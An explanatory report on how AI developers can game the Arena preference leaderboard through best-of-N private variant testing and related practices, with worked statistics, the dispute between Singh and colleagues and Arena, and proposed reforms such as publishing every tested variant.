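# Proposed reforms to stop AI developers gaming preference leaderboards

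## How does a preference leaderboard work, and how can a developer game it?

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by people's choices between pairs of answers. Visitors enter any prompt they like, read two answers and pick the one they prefer. Ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, use the same questions for every model and mark the replies against an answer key. Preference voting suits open-ended work, such as drafting a letter, where nobody can write an answer key in advance.

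The largest preference leaderboard is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, within a research group called LMSYS. The project moved to its own website in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The team then formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The company has called itself Arena since 28 January 2026, when it announced the change and reported a monthly audience of more than 5 million people. The site had gathered about 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described its method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

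The developer is the company or group that makes a model and enters it on a leaderboard, and the operator is the organisation that runs the leaderboard.

### From a prompt to a vote

Arena calls each comparison between two models a battle. A visitor enters a prompt, such as a request for a polite letter turning down a wedding invitation. Arena chooses two models without the visitor's input, sends both the prompt, and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names keeps voters from judging a model by its reputation.

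Arena also lets visitors choose two named models and compare them, but according to its *FAQ*, those votes don't affect the rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in March 2026 the company began turning 10% of one-to-one chats into battles, and that since May 2026 it has counted the resulting votes, although these users hadn't asked for a battle. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena corrects for both biases when it computes the scores. It also discards votes where an answer reveals which model wrote it, and votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. Those filters deal with careless or dishonest voters, but a developer can game the ranking without any false votes.

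### From votes to a score

The obvious way to rank models would be to count how often each one wins. This fails because opponents differ: a model that mostly met weak rivals would look better than one that mostly met strong ones. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns battle results into one strength number per model. The Arena score is that number, rescaled to points like those of the Elo system in chess. If models A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

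$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

For a model with a 50-point lead, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10 to that power is about 0.75. The model's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.75, or about 57%. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change them.

The operator's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula doesn't allow for ties, so the usual fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Because the software fits all the scores together, it can compare two models that never met in a battle. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 64% of the time. Arena at first used actual Elo ratings, which change after every battle and so depend on the order of the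 battles. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley–Terry, which gave steadier ratings and more precise estimates of error.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Arena, lists three of the conditions this method requires: a chain of battles must connect all the models, strength must be transitive (a model that beats B should also beat whatever B beats), and the results used in the calculation must be an unbiased sample. The third is the most relevant to gaming, because a developer who can choose which results the public sees can break it.

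### Why close ranks are often ties

A score based on a few thousand votes would have come out slightly differently with other voters on other days. Arena therefore shows a margin beside each score. LMArena's *Arena Rank*, the published code behind the rankings, computes this margin as a 95% confidence interval, a range drawn by a method that captures the true value about 19 times in 20. More votes narrow the range, but halving it takes roughly four times as many. In a copy of the text leaderboard from November 2026, the margin was ±10 points for a model with 4,273 votes, ±5 for one with 20,779 and ±3 for one with 84,375.

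From these intervals Arena calculates what it calls the rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could plausibly hold. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. The leader in that November table, a Google model, scored 1526±10, an interval of 1516 to 1536. No rival's interval lay wholly above that, so its best rank was 1. Two rivals' intervals reached above 1516, so its worst rank was 3. A Meta model in third place, at 1511±6, had a spread of 1 to 8. The model in 24th place, with fewer than 4,000 votes, could have ranked anywhere from 9th to 50th.

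Arena's rule is that two models are tied if their confidence intervals overlap, but its table still gives each model its own rank. For a long time the operator, then called LMArena, printed only the best rank that each model's interval allowed. This favored models with wide intervals, which were usually new models that their developers were just announcing.

The rank spread also doesn't account for a developer who tried ten models and entered the luckiest, because the interval covers only chance variation in the votes for a single model.

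### Why developers care about a few points

The gaps at the top are small. On 22 November 2026, the first model on Arena's text leaderboard was 7 points ahead of the second and 26 points ahead of the tenth. By the formula, the leader would win about 51 of 100 comparisons with the second model and about 54 of 100 with the tenth. A user who switched from the first model to the tenth might not notice. But because the scores are so close, a small gain can move a model up many places. In the November table with the margins, ten points separated 10th place from 20th.

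People outside the field see a model's rank rather than its win rate. In early 2024, Chiang and colleagues called Arena one of the most cited leaderboards of its kind and said that leading developers quoted it widely. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, claimed that its users' votes had changed how developers train their models and which ones they release. LMArena also earns money by selling evaluations to some of the same developers.

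### Four routes to a higher rank

Most of the opportunities for gaming come from a service that Arena offers before a model's launch. A developer can enter a private variant, an unreleased version under an anonymous label, and have the public vote on it. Under the leaderboard's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena keeps the variant in battles until it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then privately gives the developer the results and conversation data, and takes the variant down. If the developer later releases that model, Arena lists it with a "preliminary" score, meaning one based largely on votes from before the release. Developers may test several variants this way. The policy is stricter for models that are already public. Once testing starts, nobody can pause it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it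 is.

A developer can exploit this system, and the voters, in four ways:

- Best-of-N selection: the developer tests N private variants and publishes only the one that scored highest. Part of the winner's lead is luck, and in simulations the gain has run to tens of points.
- Entering a different version: the developer puts one model on the leaderboard and gives the public another, as Meta did with Llama 4 in April 2025.
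- Training on the leaderboard's prompts and votes: the developer uses what Arena's visitors typed and preferred to prepare a model for more of the same. The material comes from Arena's own data sharing, and also from the developer's servers, which receive every prompt that its model has to answer there.
- Pleasing the voters: the developer shapes answers to appeal at a glance, for instance by making them longer or adding headings, bold type and lists. LMSYS (2024) introduced a correction for those features, called style control, and Arena still uses it.

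None of these practices is cheating in every case, which is part of why reform is hard. Any company with several candidate versions of a model has to choose one somehow, and asking the public is a reasonable way to choose. In its FAQ, Arena defends the practice by saying that companies test many variations behind closed doors anyway, and that Arena lets ordinary users take part. Singh and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Training on real users' prompts may make a model more useful to them. Trying to produce answers that people prefer is also reasonable, since preference is what the leaderboard measures. The problem is overfitting, when a model raises its score by fitting one site's prompts and voters without getting better anywhere else. Entering a different version from the one released is the easiest of the four practices to condemn,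 because the public then sees a score for a model it cannot use.

Critics and leaderboard operators have proposed six main remedies. Each changes a different part of the system, so a remedy that blocks one way of gaming the leaderboard can leave another open.

| Reform | What would change | Route it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant | Developers could no longer hide low scores | Best-of-N selection |
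| Cap private tests | Developers would get fewer tries, and less data from them | Best-of-N selection; to a lesser extent, training on prompts and votes |
| Rank only the released model | The score would belong to a model the public can use | Entering a different version |
| Rotate hidden prompts | Developers could not prepare for the exact test | Training on prompts and votes |
| Use expert raters | Surface appeal would count for less | Pleasing the voters |
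| Use a private leaderboard, such as SEAL from the data company Scale AI | The operator would keep the prompts secret and choose the raters | Training on prompts and votes; pleasing the voters |

### The study behind much of the debate

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues released in April 2025, makes five recommendations. The first two are the first two remedies in the table, and the other three concern how often Arena shows each model and how it retires old ones. The paper's audit drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for its 2025 meeting.

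Most of the battles the team analyzed, about 1.9 million, came from records Arena had already made public. They traced scores and vote counts over time through the saved history of the leaderboard's web page. To find private variants, which the public records leave out, they collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They simulated best-of-N selection, then entered their own private variants on Arena to see whether the real leaderboard behaved the same way. They also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and measured how much the data helped.

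The lead authors worked at Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere, which makes language models and competes on Arena. Their co-authors came from Princeton, Stanford, MIT, the universities of Waterloo and Washington, and the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclose Cohere's entries, from Command R in March 2024 to Command A a year later. They say the project began in late 2024, when they noticed that their model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in battles less often than commercial rivals. They asked the organisers why, and during those talks learned that some developers were testing several variants in private.

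The authors had a grievance, and their employer stood to gain from rules that would bind its larger competitors. That is a reason to check their work, but not to dismiss it. Only a developer could have run the experiment with private variants, and anyone can redo the analysis of the battles that Arena had published. The count of private variants is harder to check because it depends on a much smaller sample that the team collected itself, and the authors named companies in that part. By the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* reached NeurIPS, they had removed the names of Meta, Google and OpenAI from the abstract but kept the numbers.

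## How much does picking the best of many private variants raise a score?

A developer that tests ten private variants and publishes only the best one raises its score for two reasons. Part of the gain is luck, because the voters who happened to judge that variant were more favourable than average. The rest is real, because voters like some variants more than others and testing helps the developer find the favourite. As new votes come in, the part due to luck disappears and the real part remains. Singh and colleagues have argued with Arena about the size of the gain, but the two sides were often measuring different parts of it.

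### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters the same model three times under three labels. Each copy has a true score of 1200, but different voters compare it with different opponents on different prompts, so the measured scores might be 1192, 1203 and 1211. Their average, 1202, is close to the true score, but the developer publishes the highest, 1211. The errors would vary if the developer did this again, but the highest of the three scores would still be too high on average.

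Singh and colleagues give a short proof that this happens whatever the distribution of the scores. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that a single measured score falls below $x$. The highest of $N$ independent scores falls below $x$ only if all $N$ of them do, and the chance of that is $F(x)^N$. For any $F(x)$ between 0 and 1, $F(x)^N$ is smaller than $F(x)$, so the highest score is less likely than a single score to be low. Adding up the difference over all values of $x$ gives the expected gain:

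$$E[\text{best of } N] - E[\text{one score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(x) - F(x)^N \right) dx$$

With two or more variants, the gain is zero only if the scores don't vary at all.

The size of the gain depends on how noisy the scores are. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, the standard error of an Arena score (the typical size of its chance error) is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes. A thousand votes, the minimum that Arena's policy sets for a private variant, give a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected gain is the standard error multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of variants, which is 0.85 for 3 variants, 1.54 for 10 and 2.00 for 27. As an illustration, a developer with identical variants and 1,000 votes on each would expect to gain about 9 points from the best of 3, 17 from the best of 10 and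 22 from the best of 27.

The first few extra variants raise the score most. Going from 10 variants to 27 adds only 5 points. More votes shrink the gain. With 3,000 votes on each variant, the standard error drops to about 6 points, and the best of 10 gains about 10 points instead of 17.

### When the variants really differ

Most developers would test variants that differ rather than identical copies. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer near the end of a project usually has several candidates that perform similarly overall but excel at different tasks, because their final stages of training differed. The candidates' true Arena scores will also differ.

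Suppose those true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. This is an assumption for the sake of the example, though not a wild one, since a variant 20 points above the average would win only about 53 of 100 comparisons with an average one. The measured scores now vary for two reasons, and the two sources combine as squares:

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 11^2} \approx 23$$

Picking the best of 10 variants therefore raises the score by about 35 points (1.54 × 23). True differences between variants account for about 77% of the variance in scores (20² out of 20² + 11², or 400 out of 521), so about 77% of the gain is real. If Arena measured the winner again with new voters, its score would drop by about 8 points, leaving a gain of about 27.

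| Variants tested | Gain if identical (all luck) | Gain if true scores vary by 20 points | Part that survives new votes | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| 27 | 22 | 46 | 35 | 11 |

*Illustration only: 1,000 votes per variant, evenly matched opponents, gains in Arena points.*

Picking the best of many private variants raises the score more when the variants differ than when they are identical, but the part of the gain due to luck is smaller. Chance alone determines which of several identical copies scores highest, and it matters less when people clearly prefer some variants to others.

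If Arena discarded the pre-release votes when a model was released, the gain from lucky early votes would disappear immediately. If it pools them with new votes, the gain shrinks gradually. In the example of 10 identical variants, pooling would reduce the 17-point gain to about 8 points after 1,000 new votes and to under 2 after 9,000. By then, the launch and the headlines about the model's rank would be over. Arena marks such early scores as preliminary.

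### How many variants developers have tested

In early 2025, Singh and colleagues looked for private variants on Arena by running a script that entered about 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models who they were. Most replied, and a variant labelled "kronus", for example, answered 73 times that it was Llama, Meta's family of models.

Using this method, they attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and one or two each to OpenAI, Nvidia, Alibaba, Reka, StepFun and xAI. In about 500 more battles on Arena's vision leaderboard, which ranks models that can interpret images, they found another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

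These numbers are probably too low. Fourteen other variants never identified their maker, and the sample could easily have missed short-lived ones. But individual attributions are uncertain, because models can be wrong about who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental entries answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers assigned them to Arena because they recognised the labels. Two of the 27 variants attributed to Meta were identified from a single reply each. The paper also places all 27 in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, although its table of daily battles lists at least two of them in February.

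Setting $N$ to 27 in the formula assumes that all the variants competed for one place, but Meta might have used some as successive drafts or as candidates for different members of the Llama 4 family. In their NeurIPS abstract, Singh and colleagues describe an unnamed developer that tested 27 variants and then made one public, in second place on the leaderboard. That fits best-of-27 selection but doesn't show how the developer chose.

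Developers may have been testing several private variants at once by November 2024. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Arena on 14 November, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Gemini version took the lead on 21 November. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a developer could top the table twice in a week without testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but frequent releases might produce the same pattern.

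In its reply to the study, Arena didn't deny that developers test many variants, but said that any developer could submit as many as the system had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had counted six from Cohere across both leaderboards, and say Cohere had never tested privately before it began these experiments.

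### How large was the simulated gain?

Singh and colleagues could see that the private variants existed but not their scores, so they estimated the gain by simulation. They created a hypothetical family of variants with true scores averaging 1200, generated battles for each, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results. They then recorded the highest score as they increased the number of variants to 50.

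The second version of the paper gives two different results. The box summarising the findings reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the description of the simulation and the appendix explaining it both report about 50 points from 20. These can't both be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 cannot score lower on average than the best of 10. The 50-point figure is the one to use, since it appears in every explanation of the calculation. The 100-point figure looks like a leftover from the original version, which Arena had criticised for claiming a gain of that size. Neither number appears in the NeurIPS abstract or in the text of the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues prepared for the conference.

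Even the 50-point gain depends on an assumption about how widely the variants' scores are spread. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies that the measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need a standard deviation of 65, and two variants from the same developer would then typically differ by more than 70 points. The researchers didn't have the real variants' scores, so they could not check either spread.

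Another simulation showed how selection can change a ranking. One imaginary developer entered several private variants and published the best, while its rival entered a single model. The first developer's variants were weaker on average, yet the one it published finished above the rival's model. The slides keep this comparison, which is in some ways more useful than the disputed number of points because it doesn't depend on a particular gain, only on the two developers being close enough for selection to reverse their order.

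### What happened when Cohere tried it

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a small test on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images and text, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 (with a margin of 21 to 22 points) and the other scored 1069 (19 to 23). Four other models scored between them. The researchers stopped at two copies to avoid taking up more of the voters' time.

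A gap of 17 points for one model is about what chance should produce. Margins of that width imply a standard error of about 11 points, as in the illustration above. Two identical models measured with that error will differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time.

The researchers also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong release candidates in Cohere's internal tests, and each did slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1059 (margin 18 to 23) and 1097 (margin 25 to 29), with nine models in between. This 38-point gap, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, is harder to attribute to chance, because identical models would produce one that large only about 3 times in 100.

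After subtracting the expected noise, that pair suggests a standard deviation of about 24 points in true scores, close to what the 50-point simulation needs. But it is one pair from one developer, and Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, so the gap may have been wider than usual. The experiment supports the idea that real candidates can differ by tens of points on Arena, but it can't establish how much they usually differ.

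### Arena's rebuttal

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, disputes both the simulation and the experiment. Its main objection to the simulation is that the researchers drew random numbers from a bell curve and chose its spread arbitrarily. A wider curve gives a larger maximum, so in LMArena's view the claimed gain reflected the researchers' choice of spread and nothing about the leaderboard. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and LMArena expected that gain to shrink to zero as new votes came in.

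*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes the same case in more detail, traces the smaller number to a simulation that started from real Arena data and then entered *identical* submissions. The note argues that the original study mixed up the choice between models with different true scores with the chance error in measuring those scores. On this view, a benchmark is meant for choosing the better model, so only the chance error is a bias, and it becomes negligible with enough votes.

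Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlapped. It argued that the difference was therefore ordinary statistical noise and that there was no evidence the rankings would differ. Arena also complained that the paper omitted the intervals, although Arena had supplied them.

The closest the Cohere side has come to a reply is the second version of the paper. It includes the intervals, and its simulation generates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, which Arena had said the original didn't do. Singh and colleagues also added calculations that put the gain at 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and at about 56 if the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20. They stress that most of the larger gain would remain however many votes Arena collected.

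Both figures are somewhat high because they come from a rough formula, $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, instead of the exact factor for the best of $N$. The exact factor gives about 14 points for identical variants and 47 for differing ones. The gain for identical variants, which is pure luck, is close to Arena's estimate of 11 points.

Arena's choice of 3,000 votes also makes the problem look smaller. According to the same reply, Arena had been announcing the scores of privately tested models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The best of 50 identical variants would have gained about 17 points by luck after 2,000 votes, and about 25 after 1,000. Fifty variants is an extreme case, and Arena is right that the gain from luck shrinks as votes accumulate.

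Its point about overlapping intervals is weaker. It answers the claim that identical copies got substantially different scores, but not the complaint about selection, because picking the highest score turns this kind of noise into a gain. If a developer repeatedly enters two identical copies with standard errors of 11 points and publishes the higher score, it will gain about 6 points on average, even though the intervals overlap almost every time.

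### How much of the gain is a distortion?

Arena has the stronger statistical argument about the word "bias". Singh and colleagues apply the word in their appendix to the whole gain, including the part from real differences between variants. If a developer tests ten variants and releases one that voters truly prefer by 27 points, those 27 points are not an error in its score, because Arena's voters do like the model that much. Only the 8 points of luck in the illustration misstate how well the released model would do in future battles.

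The lucky boost from picking the best of many private variants still matters at the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close, but a few thousand new votes remove most of it.

Even the real part of the gain may come from overfitting to the leaderboard, which more votes can't fix. A variant might win because it reasons more accurately or because it writes friendlier introductions, and both advantages would persist if it were measured again. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, suspected that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length did well with voters regardless of the underlying model's quality. If the variants differ mostly in features like these, testing more of them makes it easier to find the one that best suits the leaderboard.

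The Decoder, an AI news site, quoted Arena's team as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Cohere's summary of the study instead says that unlimited private attempts make it hard to tell progress from "strategic optimization". A later critique, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), cites the study and concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well models perform on long and consequential tasks. It adds no new measurement of the gain from private testing.

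The real part of the gain does little to mislead someone who only wants to know which available model Arena's voters prefer. But the ranking could badly mislead someone who uses it to compare developers, as the simulation with two developers shows, because one company's score may be the best of 27 attempts while another's comes from its only attempt.

Arena's first public response did not address the effect of picking the best variant. According to Willison, Arena said that it published only the score of the model a developer released, and that this stopped developers from simply reporting their highest score. Willison objected that a developer can release whichever variant scored highest, and so still get the highest score published.

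Knowing the spread of true scores among one developer's variants would settle most of the argument. With a spread of 5 points, picking the best of 10 variants gains little beyond luck, but with a spread of 25, it can move a model by dozens of places. Arena has the votes needed to calculate the spread but did not report it in its rebuttal. Willison asked for something close to this, a footnote beside each leading model with the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release.

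## Would publishing every tested variant solve the problem?

Singh and colleagues want Arena to ban score retraction, which means withdrawing a tested variant so that its result never appears. Under their proposal, every result "must be permanently published upon submission", including those of private variants. Developers would also state how many variants they had tested before each launch, including past launches. Outsiders can't currently reconstruct this history from Arena's public records.

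A published list would need to show the number of votes behind each score. A variant withdrawn after 300 votes would have a margin of error of about ±39 points, which is too wide for a useful comparison with a variant that stayed for 3,000 votes and has a margin of ±12.

### Correcting a winning score

Suppose two developers each test ten private variants, with 1,000 votes on each, and each releases its best one, which scored 1435. The first developer's scores average 1400 with a standard deviation of 23 points, and the second's average 1417 with a standard deviation of 12. Someone who sees only the leaderboard would call the two models equal.

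With all twenty scores, a reader can estimate how much of each winner's lead over its own family is luck. A standard method pulls the winner back towards the family's average:

$$\text{corrected score} = m + \left(1 - \frac{e^2}{s^2}\right)(x - m)$$

Here $x$ is the winner's score, $m$ is the family's average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the family's scores, and $e$ is the standard error of a single score, about 11 points after 1,000 votes. For the first developer, the bracketed term is 0.77, so the winner keeps 27 points of its 35-point lead and its corrected score is 1427. For the second developer, chance explains most of the spread, so the bracketed term is only 0.16 and the corrected score is 1420.

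So the first developer probably released the slightly better model, although the second developer's candidates were better on average. Someone choosing a model would care about the released models, while an investor comparing the two companies might care more about the averages.

The correction is rough because ten scores give only an approximate idea of the spread. It also assumes that the developer chose its ten candidates before seeing any votes. If the developer built the tenth variant using what it had learned about the other nine, the scores record a series of improvements, and pulling the last score back towards the average would penalise that variant unfairly. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, exclude such cases from their statistical method. They suggest that operators ask each developer for the number of candidates and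 a record of how it fixed the list before any feedback arrived.

### Would a partial rule be enough?

The mildest version of the reform would publish only the number of variants each developer tested. Readers could then distinguish a developer that made one attempt from one that made 27. They could also calculate an upper limit on the average boost from luck, which is 17 points for the best of ten variants with 1,000 votes each. But both developers in the example tested ten variants, so readers couldn't work out from the number alone that they should deduct 8 points from one score and 15 from the other.

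Yang and Chen show how much the missing information can matter on the Open LLM Leaderboard, an ordinary benchmark on which every model answers the same questions. Similar variants tend to get the same questions right, so their scores rise and fall together, and each extra variant adds less chance of a lucky high score than an unrelated one would. In the scenarios they tried, picking the best of 27 related variants called for as much extra caution as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

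Outsiders also can't easily guess how alike the variants are. For one family of five, the correlation between variants was 0.90 across all the questions pooled. On the combined score used for ranking, it was 0.46 or 0.92, depending on whether the calculation treated single questions or whole subjects as the source of random variation. On Arena, each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so chance should affect the variants' scores more independently, but readers still wouldn't know how much the true scores differ.

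The estimated boost from reporting the best of many variants also depends on the method of analysis. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated this boost for 27 variants on a sample of 4,676 Arena matches and got 32, 45 or 56 points, depending on the evaluation pipeline.

Another option is to publish every variant after a delay. Singh and colleagues suggest that Arena could release details each quarter of the models it tested in the previous quarter. If a developer tested its variants in early April and launched in the middle of the month, Arena would not disclose them until July. The record would be complete, but the launch coverage would have ended long before. Arena could shorten the wait by releasing the scores on launch day, when the product is no longer secret, and by setting a fixed later date for variants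 that never lead to a launch.

Arena could also publish the variants' scores under their anonymous labels. Readers would see how much unreleased models vary in general, but without the developers' names they couldn't count any one company's attempts or correct its winner's score. Adding the developer's name to each label would solve that while still hiding how the variants differ. However, a developer's list might then mix candidates for a small, cheap model with candidates for a large one. The family's scores would look more widely spread than they should, and readers would deduct too little for luck.

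All these versions of the reform need to define a variant. Under its policy of 8 September 2025, LMArena (2025) let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's replies. Two entries could therefore share an underlying model and differ only in those instructions. Whether they count as one attempt or two would affect every number the reform makes public.

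### The costs, and some replies

Arena rejected the proposal when the study appeared. TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* quotes the company as saying that it "makes no sense" to show scores for unreleased models, because other people can't test them. This is a good reason not to rank such models alongside publicly available ones, but a weaker reason not to list them separately, since readers would need the discarded variants' scores only to interpret the published one. Arena is right that outsiders couldn't check the scores by repeating the test, so readers would have to trust its figures unless it also released the votes.

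Publishing every score immediately would also reveal commercial information to rivals, such as how good an unannounced model is and perhaps that a launch is near. Singh and colleagues accept that models need anonymity before release, which is hard to reconcile with immediate publication unless the developer's name stays hidden until launch. That anonymity is already weak, because they could identify the makers of most of the private variants they found by asking the models. Still, a rival that knows a model exists doesn't necessarily know its score, and delaying publication until launch day would remove most of the harm.

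Some developers would probably test less, and might keep early models off the site to avoid a permanent record of a weak result. Visitors would then lose the chance to try those models, and Arena, which sells evaluations to developers, might lose business. But companies with public models already can't stop their scores from being published, and they still enter. If a company gave up testing ten variants because it would have to show all ten, the reform would have achieved much of its purpose. Any estimate of how many companies would stop testing altogether is a guess.

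A developer could hide some of its variants by asking a partner company or a friendly laboratory to enter them. Arena could require everyone who enters a model to declare who trained it, and could remove a developer's models from the leaderboard if the declaration proved false. Asking a model who trained it would catch only careless developers, since a developer can train a model to name a different maker. Secret partnerships are also riskier than entering another variant, because more people know about them.

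Selection that happens before a developer enters any variant is harder to prevent. A developer could train a model on Arena's released votes to predict which answers visitors will prefer, use it to score a hundred variants in-house, and enter only the best one, so the public record would list a single attempt.

One existing stand-in for the leaderboard is ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with an AI judge in place of voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's rankings. Arena replies that ArenaHard does not represent the live leaderboard. A test that ranks different companies' models well may also be poor at separating near-identical variants of one model.

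Disclosure would still help if developers selected variants in-house using a stand-in for Arena's voters. The stand-in can't identify which variant those voters will favour by chance, because they haven't voted yet. The developer would gain only from real improvement and any overfitting to the voters' tastes.

### When every entry is public

Publishing every score would not remove the advantage of having many entries. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a leaderboard with no private testing, where a developer enters several copies of the same model and all of them appear in the ranking. Each copy gets its own votes and so its own chance of a lucky score, and people notice only the developer's highest place.

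The researchers treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. Then they added between one and five copies of each model in turn and recorded the best place that any copy reached. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts.

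If Arena ranked every private variant in its main table, a developer with 27 variants would have 27 chances at first place. To avoid this, Arena would need to list the variants outside the ranking, beside the model the developer released.

Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models, and no model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies and ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1203 and B scores 1211, the operator lowers B's score to 1203. If A scores 1211 and B scores 1203, both scores stand. Either way, the developer's best score is A's score, so the second copy brings almost no benefit.

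The method doesn't require anyone to know which entries are copies. A developer can also enter ten models that really differ and be judged by the best of them, provided it can say beforehand which one that is. If it guesses wrong, a good model would be marked down. Hays and colleagues offer a version that ignores the developer's ranking of its models once there are enough votes to separate two models with confidence. They also think private testing would be useful here, because it lets developers find out the right order first.

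### Arena's alternative: more votes after release

In its April 2025 reply to the study, Arena planned to keep measuring models after release. It would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if more than 10 models had been in pre-release testing in parallel. Most of the benefit from lucky scores comes from the first few variants, so a developer could get most of it without crossing that threshold. If the threshold applied to each developer, it would have covered Meta, which had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in early 2025 by the study's count, but not Google, which had 10.

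Arena adopted a broader and vaguer rule. It appears in LMArena's policy update of 8 September 2025, and Arena's changelog records the new tag, now called "preliminary", on 18 September. The tag applies to any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released, even if there was only one variant. It stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't specify how many. Arena's later policy uses the same words.

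Neither version of the policy specifies whether pre-release votes still count after the tag comes off. In the earlier example with 10 identical variants, about 6 of the 17 points gained by luck remain after 2,000 new votes if Arena pools old and new votes, and none remain if it drops the old ones. Hays and colleagues would allow private tests on the condition that the operator ranks the released model on new votes alone, so that developers can't benefit from luck in the test.

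Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog.

Fresh votes can't remove the advantage of having chosen the variant that voters like best, which accounted for 27 of the 35 points in the earlier illustration. Readers also can't learn from fresh votes or the tag whether the developer made one attempt or 27, since the tag would appear in both cases. An operator could use both fresh votes to make the score accurate and disclosure to show how many attempts the developer made.

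Since September 2025, Arena has added a ban on retraction to its policy for public models, but developers can still withdraw private variants.

### What happened when medicine required disclosure

Medical researchers faced a similar problem. A company that ran several trials of a drug, or measured several outcomes in one trial, could report whichever came out best. Registration requires researchers to list a trial in a public database before it starts and to name its primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment. In the United States, a 2007 law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the government's register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome.

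*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000.

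Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, many more trials might have looked like successes. The comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because medicine changed in other ways over the same decades. Ordinary care improved, for example, so a new drug had less room to improve patients' health further.

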